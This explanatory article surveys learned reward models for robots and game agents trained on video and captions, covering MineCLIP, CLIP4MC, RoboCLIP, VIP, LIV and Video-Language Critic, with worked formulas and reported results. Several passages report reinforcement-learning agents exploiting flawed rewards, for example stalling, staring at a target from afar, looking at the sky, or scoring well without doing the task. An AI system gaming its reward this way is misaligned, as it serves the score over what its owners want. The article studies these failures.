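# Learning reward models for robots and embodied agents from video and language

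## What is a learned reward, and why train it on video and captions?

In robotics, a learned reward model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a score for how well a robot is carrying out the instruction. Robots trained by trial and error need such a score, and engineers long wrote a separate scoring rule by hand for each task. Since the early 2020s, researchers have increasingly trained reward models on video paired with text, such as narrated gameplay, captioned clips of people handling objects, and robot recordings labelled with commands. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to produce such scores.

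Take a robot arm at a kitchen counter with the instruction "put the red cup in the sink". A blue cup stands beside the red one. The program that chooses the arm's next movement from what its cameras show is the policy, and one attempt at the task from start to end is an execution (papers also call it an episode, a rollout or a trajectory). In reinforcement learning the robot makes many attempts, each step of an attempt earns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, state the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest

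$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. No cup and no sink appears in this formula. Everything the robot's owner wants has to enter through $r_t$, and if $r_t$ is as high for the blue cup as for the red one, the algorithm has no reason to prefer the red.

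A reward model computes $r_t$, or a quantity used to compute it. It is a function $R(o_{1:t}, \ell)$ of the images up to the present moment, $o_{1:t}$, and the instruction, $\ell$. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early project built on the video game Minecraft, used the same form, mapping a language goal and a snippet of video to a single number. The function takes a sequence of images because the latest one can be ambiguous. A gripper holding the red cup over the rim of the sink looks much the same whether it is moving the cup in or out. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats progress as depending on the history of the attempt, which a single frame may not show. Some models go further and score only the finished video.

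### Four kinds of score

In this literature, "reward" can mean a success score, a progress score, or a preference. Suppose a robot is told to put a red cup in the sink. A success score measures whether the cup is in the sink, either as a yes or no or as a probability. A progress score rates the current moment from 0 to 1, perhaps 0.2 when the gripper reaches the cup, 0.5 when the cup is in the air, and 1 when it rests in the sink. A preference ranks two attempts at the same instruction. An attempt that drops the cup just short of the sink ranks above one that never touches it, and nobody has to give either attempt an exact score.

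Expected future return differs from the other quantities because it depends on which policy acts next. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) uses the standard definitions, in which the return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on and the value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if policy $\pi$ continues. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the red cup has just slipped back onto the counter, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Under a skilled policy that recovers in ten steps four times out of five, the state's value is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72. Under a clumsy policy that recovers as quickly but only one time in five, the value is about 0.18, even though the images and the progress are identical.

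A value function predicts reward, so it still needs a reward to predict, but it plays a similar role in training to a learned reward. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot policy trained alongside a value function that starts as a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. The policy learns from a label showing whether each action turned out better than the value function predicted.

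One network can return several of these scores. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model that outputs progress and success for every frame of a video and, given two videos, a preference between them.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward comes only at the end of an episode or on success, while a dense reward comes at every step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) compares the two in simulated manipulation tasks. Its sparse reward is one on reaching a goal state and zero otherwise. Its hand-written dense reward for a kitchen adds two negative distances, from the gripper to the object's handle and from the object to its target. If the red cup were on the counter 0.6 metres from the sink, its target, and the gripper were 0.4 metres from its handle, the dense reward would be −1.0. It would rise to −0.6 as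 the gripper reached the handle, before the cup had moved.

Whether a reward is sparse or dense can determine whether an agent learns anything. On four Minecraft tasks with animals, such as milking a cow, Fan and colleagues found that agents trained only on the final success signal succeeded in at most 0.3% of attempts. With a hand-written dense reward, they averaged between 42% and 63%, though results varied widely between training runs. An untrained agent almost never milks a cow by accident, so the sparse reward stays at zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

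Progress scores don't have to be given at every step. Lee and colleagues give a single score from 1 to 5 at the end of an execution. In a simulated comparison on three manipulation tasks, they trained models to predict either success or progress from the full video, then trained policies on the predictions. Policies trained on predicted progress improved nearly as fast as policies trained on the true success signal, while those trained on predicted success did significantly worse. A continuous scale and a five-step scale worked about equally well. Part of the benefit of progress scores therefore comes from partial credit rather than frequent feedback.

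### From a progress score to a reward at every step

The usual way to turn a progress score into a dense reward is to reward the change in progress at each step. If the reward were the score itself, a policy could earn more by stalling than by finishing the task. A policy that lifts the red cup and holds it in the air at 0.5 for a hundred steps would collect 50, while one that puts the cup in the sink after a handful of steps, ending the attempt, would collect 2 or 3.

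| What happens | Progress | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt begins | 0.0 | |
| The gripper reaches the red cup | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| The cup leaves the counter | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| The cup slips and lands back on the counter | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| The gripper lifts it again | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| The cup rests in the sink | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The rewards add up to 1.0. Those for the slip and the second lift cancel, so a policy gains nothing by dropping the cup and picking it up again, and it gets zero reward for holding the cup still. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, calculates reward the same way. When the per-step rewards are summed, the intermediate progress values cancel, leaving the final progress minus the initial progress. An attempt that reaches 0.9 and then loses all of that progress gets a total reward of zero.

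Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, add the change to an ordinary task reward and include the discount factor:

$$r_t^{\text{shaped}} = r_t^{\text{env}} + \beta\,[\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t].$$

Here $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the environment's own reward for completing the task, $p_t$ is the predicted progress and $\beta$, normally 1, sets the weight of the added term. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, holding the cup at 0.5 progress now reduces the reward by 0.005 a step. Nie and colleagues also set progress to zero in terminal states, so the last step subtracts the progress reward given earlier. Without discounting, the added term then sums to zero over a completed attempt that began at zero progress, and only the task reward distinguishes success from failure. Across 40 simulated tasks, this method raised average success by about 18 percentage points over the task reward alone, with the same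 amount of training.

This method is called potential-based reward shaping, and a theorem shows that adding such a term leaves the best policy unchanged. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a progress function of the full state of the world, whereas a reward model receives only camera images, which show part of that state, so the guarantee does not carry over. Differencing also gives wrong rewards when the scores are wrong. In Nie and colleagues' example, a cup slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf. If the model's score still rises from 0.5 to 0.6 during the slip, because progress always rose with time in its training videos, the policy receives a reward of +0.1 for dropping the cup.

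### Why one reward per task does not scale

The distance-based reward for the red cup needs the coordinates of the gripper, the cup and the sink. A simulator provides these coordinates. Lee and colleagues observe that in real settings, where they aren't readily available, researchers either label executions by hand or tune brittle reward formulas through long trial and error. Even with a simulator, writing rewards for many tasks takes a lot of work. For this reason, Fan and colleagues provided dense rewards for only a small subset of the 1,581 Minecraft tasks they defined with automatic success checks. Another 1,560 tasks, including "build a haunted house with zombie inside", have no straightforward success test.

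A trained classifier removes the need for coordinates. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common practice in real-world reinforcement learning to train a network to recognise success at a task and use its yes-or-no output as the reward. This reward is sparse, which causes problems on long tasks, and it works for only one task. If the classifier recognises "red cup in the sink" and the owner wants the blue cup on the shelf, someone has to gather new examples and train another classifier.

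Text changes this because the task becomes an input. The same network can score the same video against "put the red cup in the sink" and "put the blue cup in the sink", and the scores should differ. Specifying a new task then takes only a sentence. Fan and colleagues tested this with "hunt pig", a task their agent had not practised. The agent at first succeeded 1.3% of the time, and it reached 46% after further training with the model's score for the new phrase and the game's own success check. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward and the same amount of training stayed at zero, so the reward was usable but the agent still needed prior experience.

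Goals stated in words can also omit details. "In the sink" doesn't specify whether the cup must stand upright or whether tossing it in counts. Zhang and colleagues note that a goal image specifies such details better, but someone has to produce it, and a change in camera angle can disrupt comparisons with it. Most of the progress models they review use goals stated in language.

### What the videos show and what the text says

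Reward models can be trained on video without a record of the motor commands, which a policy trained by imitation needs, because they only evaluate behaviour. *TimeRewarder* (2025), for example, learns its rewards from videos without action labels. This makes it possible to use footage of people and games, which is far more plentiful than footage of robots. The text that comes with the footage varies in how it relates to the picture.

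In game videos, the language comes from narration rather than written labels. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript. They extracted 640,000 pairs, each combining a 16-second snippet with the words spoken at that time. They then trained their model contrastively on these pairs, raising the similarity of matching video and text and lowering that of mismatched pairs.

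Video of people doing household tasks usually comes with text written specifically to describe it. For the EPIC-KITCHENS dataset, introduced in *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen et al., 2018), 32 people filmed their own cooking and washing-up with head-mounted cameras. They then narrated their recordings in short phrases such as "wash carrot", because the researchers reasoned that whoever performed an action is best qualified to label it. *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020) reports 55 hours of video and 39,600 labelled action segments.

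Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, worked in the opposite order. They gave crowdworkers a caption with blanks, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and asked them to choose the objects, film the action and fill in the blanks. This produced 108,499 clips of two to six seconds across 174 templates. Each template has about 620 clips on average, filmed with whatever objects the workers chose, so the clips show what dropping looks like regardless of what is dropped.

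All of these captions describe, more or less accurately, what happens in the video. An instruction to a robot may not, because the robot may fail to carry it out. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into more than a million recordings of 22 embodiments, or robot bodies, from single arms to four-legged machines. Most of the skills are variations on picking things up and putting them down. A typical instruction, quoted by Lee and colleagues, is "place the mug in the sink". But most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, made to show a policy how to do the task. Lee and colleagues gave every Open X-Embodiment recording they used the top grade of 5, so a model that returned 5 for any robot video would make no error on those examples.

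*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a rarer kind of data, a record of policies being tested. Evaluators at seven universities arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two policies on it one after the other, without knowing which was which. They gave each execution a progress score from 0 to 100, stated which they preferred and explained why in their own words. The executions include many real failures. The score reflects the furthest point an execution reached, whereas the grades in *RoboReward* describe its final state, so the two differ when a robot gets the red cup into the sink and then knocks it out again. Lee and colleagues nevertheless convert *RoboArena* scores directly into *RoboReward* grades.

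Recent training sets mix all these sources. The one used for *Robometer* has over a million recordings from 21 robot platforms together with human video, simulation and failed attempts. Real failures are still scarce, so researchers also create artificial ones from successful recordings, for instance by playing part of a video backwards or changing its instruction.

### What the scores are for

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use their model in four ways. In online training, the model scores each step as the robot practises, and its success prediction also ends the attempt, so a person only has to put the objects back. In offline training, the model adds rewards to stored recordings of mixed quality, and a policy learns from them without new practice. For filtering, the model searches unlabelled recordings for stretches that match an instruction, to use as demonstrations for imitation. For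 failure detection, it flags attempts that have gone wrong.

These uses tolerate different errors. Liang, Lin and colleagues observe that scores used to select among candidates only need to rank them correctly, while a policy trained on a reward optimises against it. If a filter overrates a recording of the blue cup going into the sink, one bad demonstration gets through. If the reward used in online training contains the same error, every attempt that earns the mistaken reward makes the policy more likely to move the blue cup again.

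## How does matching video to text produce a reward?

This kind of reward model scores how well a video matches a description of the task and uses that score as the reward. Training it requires videos and their accompanying text, but no ratings of how well anyone performed the task. The approach grew out of classifiers from around 2021 that output yes or no for a pair of videos or a pair of images.

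### Early classifiers

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network called DVD to judge whether two videos show the same task. They trained it on clips from the second version of the Something-Something dataset and a small set of robot demonstrations. Each training example had three videos, two of one task and one of another, and training pushed the matching pair's score towards 1 and the mismatched pair's towards 0. A matching pair might show a person closing a drawer in a bedroom and a robot arm closing one in a laboratory, so recognising hands, rooms or camera angles helped the network little. The method used text only as category labels for the clips, and a user specified a new task by filming it.

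To plan with this score, the robot used a separate network to predict the video that would follow from each of many candidate action sequences. DVD compared each prediction with the user's film, and the robot carried out the sequence with the best score. On a real arm facing a toy kitchen absent from the training data, DVD trained on robot video alone closed the kitchen door in 5 of 20 trials. Adding human video from six task categories raised that to 13, but using nine or twelve categories lowered it to 9 or 10. Human video helped, but adding more categories did not always help further, and 20 trials is a small sample. In simulation, on tasks absent from training, the robot-only model closed a drawer 67% of the time and turned a faucet 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the arm moved to the same area whatever the film showed.

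*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) describes LOReL, a classifier that is given the task as a sentence instead of a video. It takes the first image of an execution, the current image and an instruction, and returns the probability that the change between the images satisfies the instruction. The training data were 3,000 recordings of a robot arm practising at a desk, often badly. Crowdworkers watched each recording and described what the arm had done as a command, so even a clumsy recording became a correct example of the command written for it.

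Nair and colleagues created wrong examples in two ways: they paired before and after images with an instruction from another recording, and they swapped the order of the two images. Swapping makes the example wrong because "put the red cup in the sink" does not describe a cup moving from sink to counter. With the swapped pairs, a real robot completed five tasks 66% of the time on average, at ten trials per task, compared with 36% without them. Only tasks that move an object got worse without the swapped pairs. Success fell from 90% to 30% for opening the left drawer and from 50% to 0% for moving a stapler, while reaching for a marker or a cabinet did not change. A network can often match "open the drawer" to a recording simply because a drawer is in view, but this does not help it reject a swapped pair, which shows the same drawer.

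LOReL sees only two images, so it cannot judge an instruction about the path between them, such as "move in a circle slowly".

### How MineCLIP compares a clip with a sentence

MineCLIP, which Fan and colleagues trained on their 640,000 pairs of Minecraft clips and narration, measures how similar a video is to a text instead of giving a verdict. It starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained contrastively on images and their captions. Separate networks called encoders turn the visual input and the text each into a list of numbers called an embedding.

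MineCLIP samples 16 frames from the video clip. Its image encoder turns each frame into a list of 512 numbers, and an aggregator merges the 16 lists into one. Fan and colleagues built two versions of the aggregator. One averages the lists, which is fast but ignores the order of the frames. The other is a small transformer, a network that can take the order into account. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into another list of 512 numbers. The similarity is the dot product of the two lists, which equals the cosine of the angle between them when both are scaled to length 1.

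Training adjusts the encoders with a loss called InfoNCE. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, write it out for a successor to MineCLIP. For a batch of clips with embeddings $v_i$ and their own sentences with embeddings $t_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\lambda)} + \log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j\cdot t_i/\lambda)}\right].$$

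The first fraction is the probability of picking the right sentence for clip $i$ out of all the sentences in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right clip for sentence $i$. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. The loss depends only on how similarities compare within the batch, so it has no target for how similar a clip and a sentence should be, and it has no term for partial progress on a task.

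### From similarity to reward

While an agent practises, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with the goal text and with several negative texts that describe other tasks. Suppose the goal is "shear a sheep" and its similarity to the frames is 0.30. The negatives are "hunt a sheep", at 0.25, and "milk a cow", at 0.20. At a temperature of 0.05, the probability of the goal text is

$$P_G = \frac{e^{0.30/0.05}}{e^{0.30/0.05}+e^{0.25/0.05}+e^{0.20/0.05}} = \frac{403.4}{403.4+148.4+54.6} \approx 0.67.$$

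Random guessing among $N = 3$ texts would pick the goal one third of the time. Fan and colleagues use the excess over chance as the reward, $r = \max(P_G - 1/N,\, 0)$, which here is about 0.33. The reward depends heavily on the choice of negatives. If "hunt a sheep" also rose to 0.30, $P_G$ would drop to 0.47 and the reward to 0.13, even though the goal's similarity had not changed.

Whether the agents learned depended on subtracting chance from the probability. With the raw probability as the reward, success at milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 8.6%, and at hunting a cow from 83.5% to zero.

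Stationary objects caused a different problem, because an agent told to find a nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game world) could get a high probability, and so a high reward, at every step by staring at the portal from a distance. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues switched to rewarding the change in probability, $P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$, much as one does with progress scores. On the animal tasks, where the target wanders in and out of view, this reward cut the success rate to 7.6% for milking and to zero for cow-hunting. Neither conversion worked for every task, so a person still had to pick one for each group of tasks.

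### What the Minecraft agents learned

Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with hand-written dense rewards on eight tasks where the game can check for success. The MineCLIP agents also received the game's success signal at the end. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | MineCLIP, order-aware | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 |
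| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The order-aware version averages 37%, the hand-written rewards 45% and the success signal alone 7%. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference. With only eight tasks, and results that vary by up to 40 points between training runs, the test would miss a fairly large gap. The gain over the success signal is much clearer. CLIP without the Minecraft training produced no successes on any of the eight tasks, perhaps because the game's blocky animals look so little like real ones.

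The agent's own movements could also make the reward unreliable. Early in training, the agent jerks the camera about, producing video that looks nothing like the smooth human play MineCLIP was trained on. Fan and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt changes of action to keep the agent's video similar to that training footage.

Four further tasks have no success check in the game, so MineCLIP supplied the only reward. It also judged the results, rating 98% of attempts successful at laying carpet and 92% at digging a hole, but only 37% at finding a portal and 33% at finding an ocean. To test it as a judge, Fan and colleagues had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. The F1 score, which combines the share of successes a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right, was between 97 and 100 out of 100. On YouTube clips of five more complex activities,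 it ranged from 96 for riding a minecart to 64 for building a house. These scores are good for a model trained on raw narration, but they come from attempts that people had gathered, and an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score may produce different kinds of attempts.

### What CLIP4MC changed

Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gave a similarly high reward whenever the target was in view, near or far. This reward helps little with hunting, because the animal flees when struck and the agent has to chase it. They also blamed the training data, because YouTube narration often doesn't match what is on screen. For example, a speaker may discuss sheep while sorting an inventory.

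Their model, CLIP4MC, uses MineCLIP's architecture but different training data. They transcribed the audio again, looked for sentences that mention objects in the game, and cut a 16-second clip around each one. They split each clip where the scene changed and kept the part that best matched the sentence. They then kept half of the 1.28 million candidates, favouring clips in which the object named in the sentence takes up a lot of the picture.

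The change to the loss uses the same measurement. Jiang and colleagues treat the target's size on screen as a stand-in for how far the task has advanced, since an agent usually has to approach a thing before it can do anything with it. They began by giving less weight to pairs with a small target. This failed, because even a weakly weighted pair still ends up fully separated from the mismatched ones. So they corrupted some of the labels instead. During training, a correct clip trades places with a random wrong one with probability

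$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{target's share of the image}}{0.02},\; 0\right).$$

CLIP4MC's training never swaps a clip away from its sentence when the cow fills at least 2% of the frame, but does so 37.5% of the time when the cow fills 0.5%. The model therefore learns to give distant cows a lower similarity to the text, and the similarity rises as the agent gets closer. Over 5,000 steps of cow-hunting, the correlation between reward and the log-scaled size of the cow was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the original MineCLIP.

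Agents hunted better as a result. The table's middle column shows results for MineCLIP retrained on the cleaned data without the swapping, again in percent.

| Task | Original MineCLIP | Cleaned data only | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

Fan and colleagues' 83.5% for cows came from a different set-up, in which the agent also imitated its own best attempts. On milking, shearing and fighting, where the target stands still or comes to the agent, the three models differed much less. The zero for chickens arose because agents trained on the original MineCLIP reward tended to look up at the sky, which apparently scored well against that text.

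Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the models could find the right clip for a sentence, which is what InfoNCE trains for. Training on data filtered by object size gave slightly worse search results than training on data filtered by overall similarity, but better results on cow-hunting. So a model can be better at matching but worse as a reward. Object size is also only a rough measure of progress. A cow can fill the screen whether or not the agent has struck it, and for "dig a hole" there is no object to measure until the hole exists.

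### Scoring a whole execution

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moved the comparison to the end of the attempt. It samples 32 frames from the full execution, encodes them as one video, and takes the dot product of the video's embedding and the embedding of a task description. The robot receives that number as its reward on the last step and zero on every earlier step. *RoboCLIP* uses unchanged encoders from S3D, a video-and-text network trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities, with no robots among them.

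Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP in simulation with descriptions such as "robot closing green drawer". On three tasks, agents trained on RoboCLIP's reward alone earned more than twice the true task reward of agents trained with two established imitation methods. Those methods normally need many demonstrations but had only one, so the comparison somewhat favors RoboCLIP. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best policy from each training run, which would be impossible on a robot without a true reward.

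A video can replace the text description because S3D places both in the same space. Text did not work in a simulated kitchen that looked too different from S3D's training clips, but a single recorded demonstration was enough to train on. The policies learned the demonstrator's way of moving as well as the task. In one demonstration, the demonstrator opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained policy also twirled, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

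On harder tasks, such as turning on a faucet, the policy sometimes approached the object but failed to finish. *TeViR* (2025) reports the same problem with a RoboCLIP policy that approaches a window without closing it. One demonstration that included the robot's actions fixed most of these failures, raising performance by about 200%. When Sontakke and colleagues gave ordinary CLIP only the final image of each attempt, they got no useful signal, which they attributed to the missing motion.

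### Frozen image-text models

A single image is enough to judge whether some goals have been met. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to hold poses, using one short sentence per pose and no further training of CLIP. At each step the reward was the cosine similarity between the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers judged the attempts, counting each as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The humanoid learned five of eight poses, including the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate. It held its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Arms crossed and hands on hips both look much like plain standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues think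 CLIP could not tell them apart.

Kneeling succeeded 100% of the time with the largest public CLIP model and 0% with the three smaller ones. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly across all four models, so it did not predict where the jump in success would occur. Success also depended on how the simulation looked. The success rate for kneeling was 36% with the simulator's default colours, rose to 91% with more realistic textures, and reached 100% when the camera position was also improved.

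Rocamonde and colleagues also tried removing from the image embedding whatever has nothing to do with the goal. They add a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and draw the line $L$ through its embedding and that of the goal, $g$. For an image embedding $s$, all scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \big\rVert^2.$$

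At $\alpha = 0$ the reward is the plain cosine similarity, and at $\alpha = 1$ it depends only on the image's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". Values in between mostly worked best, and the smaller models benefited most.

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) also found that larger models gave better rewards in a simulated house. They compared versions of CLIP with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They turned the similarity between image and text into a sparse reward. The agent received 1, and the attempt ended, when the probability of the goal text, measured against other possible goals, passed a threshold. For opening apps on an emulated phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better as the goal text than "Open [app]". They attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which describe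 pictures and seldom give instructions.

### A likeness is not a measure of progress

This partly explains why these models suit poses but not multi-step tasks. An image of a kneeling humanoid shows the finished task. A clip of a gripper holding the red cup above the sink shows an unfinished one, but it already contains the cup, the sink and the right sort of movement, so its similarity to "put the red cup in the sink" may be nearly as high as that of a clip in which the cup goes in. Contrastive training does little to separate the two clips. The mismatched sentences in a batch come from other videos, mostly about other things, so a model can reject nearly all of them by recognising objects and broad actions. The batch rarely includes a sentence that is wrong only because the task is unfinished.

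Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, created such near misses by altering matching pairs of video and instruction. They ran the video backwards, put "do not" in front of the instruction, swapped the order of two steps in either the video or the text, or cut one step out. In none of the altered pairs did the video fulfil the instruction, yet image-text and video-text models fine-tuned on expert play in three game environments still gave them high scores. Agents rewarded with these similarity scores often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. LOReL had addressed reversed videos three years earlier by including swapped images in its training.

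The scores also lack a fixed scale. In the example above, 0.30 was a good match only because the other texts scored 0.25 and 0.20. *Yuheng* (2026), a recent paper on a progress model, describes this as a persistent weakness of embedding distances, which often have no calibrated meaning between 0 and 1 and become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot's body changes. A threshold or reward weight chosen for one kitchen may therefore be wrong in another.

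Methods from 2026 still use similarity, but usually add something to it. *Reward-Zero* (2026) tests direct CLIP matching as one way to track progress, and subtracts the image's similarity to the starting scene so that the agent gets more reward for leaving it. *RARM* (2026) trains a contrastive model to compare short clips and uses it to locate the robot's recent behaviour along a reference demonstration. The robot gets a reward only when the model detects forward progress with high confidence. Other models, such as LIV and Video-Language Critic, combine matching with training on the order of frames. Many newer methods prompt a vision-language model for a score directly.

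## How can a model learn progress from the order of frames?

If a video ends in success, its later frames should mostly be closer to the goal than its earlier ones. This assumption gives every frame a label at no cost, its number divided by the length of the video:

$$y_t = t/T.$$

In a 300-frame recording of a robot putting the red cup in the sink, frame 75 gets a progress label of 0.25 and frame 300 gets a label of 1. Zhang and colleagues describe frame order as the most common source of progress labels that needs no human annotation. Because every frame shows the same cup, counter and sink, the frames also provide the near misses that contrastive batches rarely contain.

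### Distance to a goal picture

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, applied the idea without any text. Their model, VIP, learned from part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. The user specifies a task with a picture of the finished state, $g$. An encoder $\phi$ turns that picture and each camera frame $o_t$ into embeddings, and the reward is the fall in the distance between them:

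$$r_t = d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1}), \qquad d(o) = \lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert.$$

As with differences in a progress score, the robot loses whatever it had gained if the cup slips back.

During training, VIP takes a clip from a video and treats the clip's last frame as the goal. One part of the loss pulls the first frame's embedding towards the goal's. The other part pushes each pair of neighbouring frames towards

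$$d(o_t) = 1 + \gamma\, d(o_{t+1}),$$

so the distance becomes a discounted count of the frames still to go. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a frame one step from the goal should lie at distance 1, a frame two steps away at 1.9, and a frame three steps away at 2.71. Ma and colleagues derived this loss by treating the people in the videos as policies pursuing goals. The unknown actions drop out of the derivation, which is why ordinary video is enough.

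In a simulated kitchen, a planner tried out many action sequences and kept those with the highest scores under VIP's reward. The planner solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With rewards from other pretrained encoders, trying more sequences often made results worse, because the planner found more ways to score well without doing the task.

On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used VIP's reward to give more weight to the useful moments in about 20 demonstrations per task. The resulting policy folded a towel in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten for plain imitation using the same encoder. It placed a toy melon in six of ten, compared with one of ten. When they trained VIP on only those demonstrations, without the human video, the policies failed every task.

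### From goal pictures to sentences

A sentence is easier to supply as a goal than a picture. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) added language by combining VIP's loss with the contrastive InfoNCE loss, which pulls the last frame of each video towards its caption. VIP's loss reduces to InfoNCE, the loss used to train CLIP, when the goal is a caption and every video consists of one repeated frame.

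LIV started from CLIP's weights and trained on an enlarged version of EPIC-KITCHENS, with 90,000 captioned segments. Although it had never trained on robot video, the distance it computed between each frame and the goal generally fell during successful robot recordings. In one recording of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the distance rose temporarily in the middle, when the robot lifted the hat higher than necessary. The distance changed less smoothly when the goal was a sentence than when it was a picture.

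These curves were a poor predictor of how well the reward would work for planning. Ma and colleagues had a planner use each model's reward to choose actions, before and after further training on recordings from the test environment. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Reward model | Simulated kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| LIV, unchanged | 1.3 | 29.7 |
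| CLIP, further trained with CLIP's loss | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, further trained with LIV's loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV, further trained with LIV's loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. The two rows for further-trained CLIP differ only in the loss, so the gain comes from using the order of frames. A model trained on human video alone almost never succeeded in the simulated kitchen.

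### Video-Language Critic

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained *Video-Language Critic* (VLC), a model that scores the video so far instead of a single frame. It samples 12 frames and encodes them with CLIP's image encoder and the caption with CLIP's text encoder. A transformer then processes the frame and caption features together and outputs a score $S$ for each point in the video. MineCLIP reduces the video to one embedding before comparing it with the text, and Alakuijala and colleagues found that this lost information about whether the task was complete. They tested both designs on 19 simulated scenes, in which the model had to score an attempt that grasped the named object above attempts that grasped other objects. Processing frames and text together raised accuracy from 60% to 80%.

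The loss adds a ranking term to contrastive training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \max\big(S(v^i_{1:t},c^i) - S(v^i_{1:t+1},c^i),\; 0\big).$$

Here $v^i_{1:t}$ is video $i$ up to step $t$, $c^i$ is its caption, $N$ is the number of pairs and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the ranking term. The matching term works like the InfoNCE loss described earlier. The ranking term adds a penalty whenever the score falls from one step to the next. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 incur a penalty of 0.1 before weighting, while a score that stays level incurs none. This trains VLC not to lower its score during a successful video, but doesn't require the score to rise at a steady rate. The ranking term raised accuracy on the 19 scenes from 80% to 88%, a gain of between one and two scenes. VLC uses any videos of failures only as mismatches for the captions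 and doesn't apply the ranking term to them.

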